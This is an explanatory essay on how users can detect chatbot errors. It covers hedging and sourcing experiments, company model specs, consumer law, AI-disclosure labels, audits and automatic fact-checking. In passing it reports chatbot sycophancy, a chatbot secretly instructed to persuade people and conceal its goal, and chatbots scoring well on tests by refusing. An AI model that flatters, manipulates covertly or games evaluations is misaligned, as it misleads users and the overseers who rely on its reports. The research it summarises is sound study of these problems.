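The simplest remedy is for a chatbot to express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 Americans, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems," and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but." All participants could also search the web.

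| Group | Correct answers | Wish to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges clearly helped. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. People without the AI did best, probably because nearly all of them searched the web, and a search engine is better than an AI that is wrong half the time.

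The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. In the first-person group, participants got 92.2% of questions right when the AI gave a correct answer without a hedge, and 89.2% when it hedged. When the AI was wrong, they got 43.6% right without a hedge and 52.0% with one. If people reacted the same way to other patterns of hedging, their accuracy would be roughly:

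| AI's accuracy | AI never hedges | AI always hedges | AI hedges only when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 85.5% | 88.2% |

These differences are small and the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that constant hedging helps users of a bad chatbot and slightly hurts users of a good one. A good chatbot should hedge where it is likely to be wrong, and its internal probabilities can partly predict where that is.

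### Would users leave?

Gulati and Oliver argue that telling people about a chatbot's limits and error rates could reduce their trust, because people prefer tools that seem authoritative. Their essay has no data on this, but in the hedging experiment, participants who saw first-person hedges wanted to use the AI less, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. One called it "very non-committal." Impersonal hedges had no such effect, so a company that chose its wording by users' reactions would pick them, even though their benefit is less certain.

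This is weak evidence that customers would leave. People answered after a single session with a free, fictional product, and it is reasonable to want to use an AI less when it is wrong half the time. Their ratings of the AI's competence and honesty hardly changed. ChatGPT's audience also kept growing after OpenAI introduced a model that declined to answer about half the questions on SimpleQA, though too much else changed for this to be conclusive.

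A company could vary how often its chatbot hedges and track whether cancellations change over several months. It has reason to worry about the result, because even a small rise in cancellations would noticeably lower the total amount the average subscriber pays before leaving.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested two features that users might welcome, explanations and sources. They asked 308 Americans factual questions that most people in a pilot study had gotten wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw right and wrong AI answers, some with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

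| Response | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Rating of justification, right / wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.5 / 3.9 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 6.0 / 5.4 |

(Participants agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the questions had surprising answers.)

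Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and people thought the explanations for wrong answers were just as good as those for right ones. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and also raised the ratings. Of the features tested here, sources come closest to passing both tests, though the ratings don't show what people would pay for.

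The best design also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people got 53% of questions right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, they would get 69% right with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Explanations would do better than sources because they also persuade people of true answers.

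Users took somewhat longer when answers included sources. On wrong answers without an explanation, they spent an average of 1.4 minutes when sources were included and 0.9 minutes when they weren't. They clicked on a source in only about a quarter of cases. The researchers had made sure the sources were real and relevant. A company that added links without checking that they supported the answer might get some of the higher ratings without helping anyone.

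Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. There were only three such explanations, so something else about those questions may have mattered, but Kim and colleagues reasonably suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions for users. Developers are more likely to remove the contradictions. That helps if they also correct the answer, but not if they only make the argument more consistent, as training did with the story model in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

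### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Honesty now includes being truthful about uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

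*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point out the risk and leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

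OpenAI has also promised to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site," according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time on the site is good for its users.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, the company rules out even white lies, asks for calibrated confidence, and tells Claude not to flatter people or foster reliance that isn't in their interest. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules, but a user who asks about her lease needs to know whether either approach works.

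OpenAI has published a measure of how often its models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts that cover 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each response from 1 to 7, and a response complies if the median of five scores is at least 6. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

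The improvement since GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously, although the older model was trained under an earlier Spec. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because the grader gave its highest score to its own model and a two-point difference could easily be chance with 596 prompts. Guo and Wolfe note that the prompts are mostly simple and that the scores don't reflect how common each situation is in real use. They plan to add longer conversations, where flattery has more time to build up. The results also predate the October revision, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully follow that version either.

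To check whether a company kept its promise about time on site, an outsider would have to inspect the training signals and the results that executives use to approve a release. Testing responses can't show this, because the promise concerns what the company rewards in training. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of requests for guidance, a measure that comes closer to real use but relies on the company's own classifier.

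In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave developers broad freedom to restrict what its models do in their products, trusting that overly restrictive products would be "less competitive in an open market." Competition may well work for restrictions, because users notice when a chatbot refuses a request, but it works less well for errors that users never discover.

### Consumer-protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report by the consumer group Public Citizen, quotes an FTC attorney's early warning about companies "tapping into unearned human trust." The report adds that the agency thought many of its concerns about such systems were outside its authority.

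The FTC has since acted on specific claims. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer," of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The same year, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records and advertised an extremely low hallucination rate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

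These cases protect honest companies from competitors that invent their accuracy figures. But they also make it riskier to advertise accuracy than charm, because a regulator can ask for the evidence behind "45% fewer errors" but can do little about "warmer and more conversational."

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The FTC was conducting a study and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since that November, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California's law, in effect since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires operators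 to disclose that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for one. It also requires them to suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither this duty nor the two state laws set a standard for how often a chatbot's answers must be right.

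### Why a label doesn't help

A notice that a chatbot is a machine can protect someone who would otherwise think a human was calling. But the notice is the same on every answer, so it can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, just as uniformly good writing can't. It could make people more cautious in general if they didn't know they were talking to a machine, but nearly all already know. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program, and Public Citizen warned that even clearly labeled chatbots can lead people to imagine a mind behind the words.

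In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a label just before the European rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that had secret instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

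| Disclosure | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, although 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. In every group, 98–99% said afterward that they had been talking to an AI. Disclosing the goal cut the chatbot's influence by about half. Participants who were told the goal also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

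It is less clear that participants made better decisions. The experiment measured how much people changed their views, not whether their beliefs became more accurate, and resisting a persuader who is right does not make beliefs more accurate. The researchers also chose issues on which a chatbot had already proved persuasive. They caution that people may get used to such notices, and that a notice's truthfulness depends on the company that writes it.

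The disclosure would probably fail the second test. Participants rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Few companies would volunteer for that, so a disclosure rule would have to bind all of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest modeling it on the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people.

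Gulati and Oliver also want companies to disclose commercial aims. A chatbot might say that its maker earns more if the user keeps subscribing or clicks on an ad. This disclosure may not halve the chatbot's influence, because users can learn to discount the one position that a campaign's chatbot argues for, but a subscription gives a company no particular reason to prefer the answer 1931 to 1927.

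### Independent audits

An audit could show buyers the errors they miss. In the earlier example of two models that got 10% and 5% of answers wrong, an auditor who checked about 430 answers from each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A comparison that counted only the one error in five that users noticed would need about 2,300 answers from each model for the same chance.

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organized an audit of this kind for news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the responses and a major inaccuracy in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, more than twice the rate of any other chatbot, mostly because of poor sourcing. Knowing about a gap that large would help a buyer, though the models tested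 are now out of date and broadcasters compete with chatbots for the same audience. The audit didn't measure whether anyone switched chatbots because of the results.

There is evidence from restaurants that such information can change a market. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. They also reported fewer hospital stays for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later disputed that result.

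An auditor has to choose which questions to ask a chatbot. If the questions are public, developers can train on them. If they are much harder than ordinary requests, the results won't show buyers what to expect. A good audit would use new questions drawn from real use and report how often the chatbot declined to answer, so that it couldn't score well by refusing everything. It could also deduct points for confident errors, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. Companies with accurate chatbots would gain customers from the audit, but those with inaccurate ones would prefer not to take part.

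### Paying for results

A buyer can also make the price depend on accuracy. Programmers already do something close to this when they stop using a model whose code fails their tests. In customer service, the software company Intercom has charged businesses 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves, and nothing for the others.

Whether per-resolution pricing rewards accuracy depends largely on what counts as resolved. Intercom has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Suppose Intercom's chatbot, Fin, fails in 20 of 100 conversations and half of those customers leave without asking for more help. The business would pay for 90 resolutions, although Fin resolved only 80 conversations. Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot would probably have counted as resolved under such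 a contract, because the false answer about his refund satisfied him at the time.

A better contract could require the supplier to return the fee if the customer came back with the same problem within a month, or if a random check found the answer wrong. This would give the supplier a reason to look for errors that customers miss. It would work better for businesses that keep records of refunds and repeat calls than for someone who asks one history question.

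### Checking answers automatically

Software can check some answers before the user sees them. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that splits a long answer into single claims and uses a language model to check each one against Google search results. Its verdicts matched those of human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the software right in 76. The software cost less than a twentieth as much as the raters.

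Such a check would also let a chatbot hedge in the right places. Suppose a chatbot gets 180 of 200 answers right. An automatic checker flags 80% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 16 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 171 | 4 | 2% |

The chatbot could recheck the 25 flagged answers and hedge only those it still couldn't confirm. Users would see hedging in at most one answer in eight, and it would usually be justified, so they would have less reason to find the chatbot noncommittal. The main drawbacks for the company would be greater use of computing power and slower replies.

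The checker can miss the same errors the chatbot makes, especially if both were trained on the same text. Search results can also mislead it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot's wrong answers came from common search results, so a checker that relied on those pages would have approved them.
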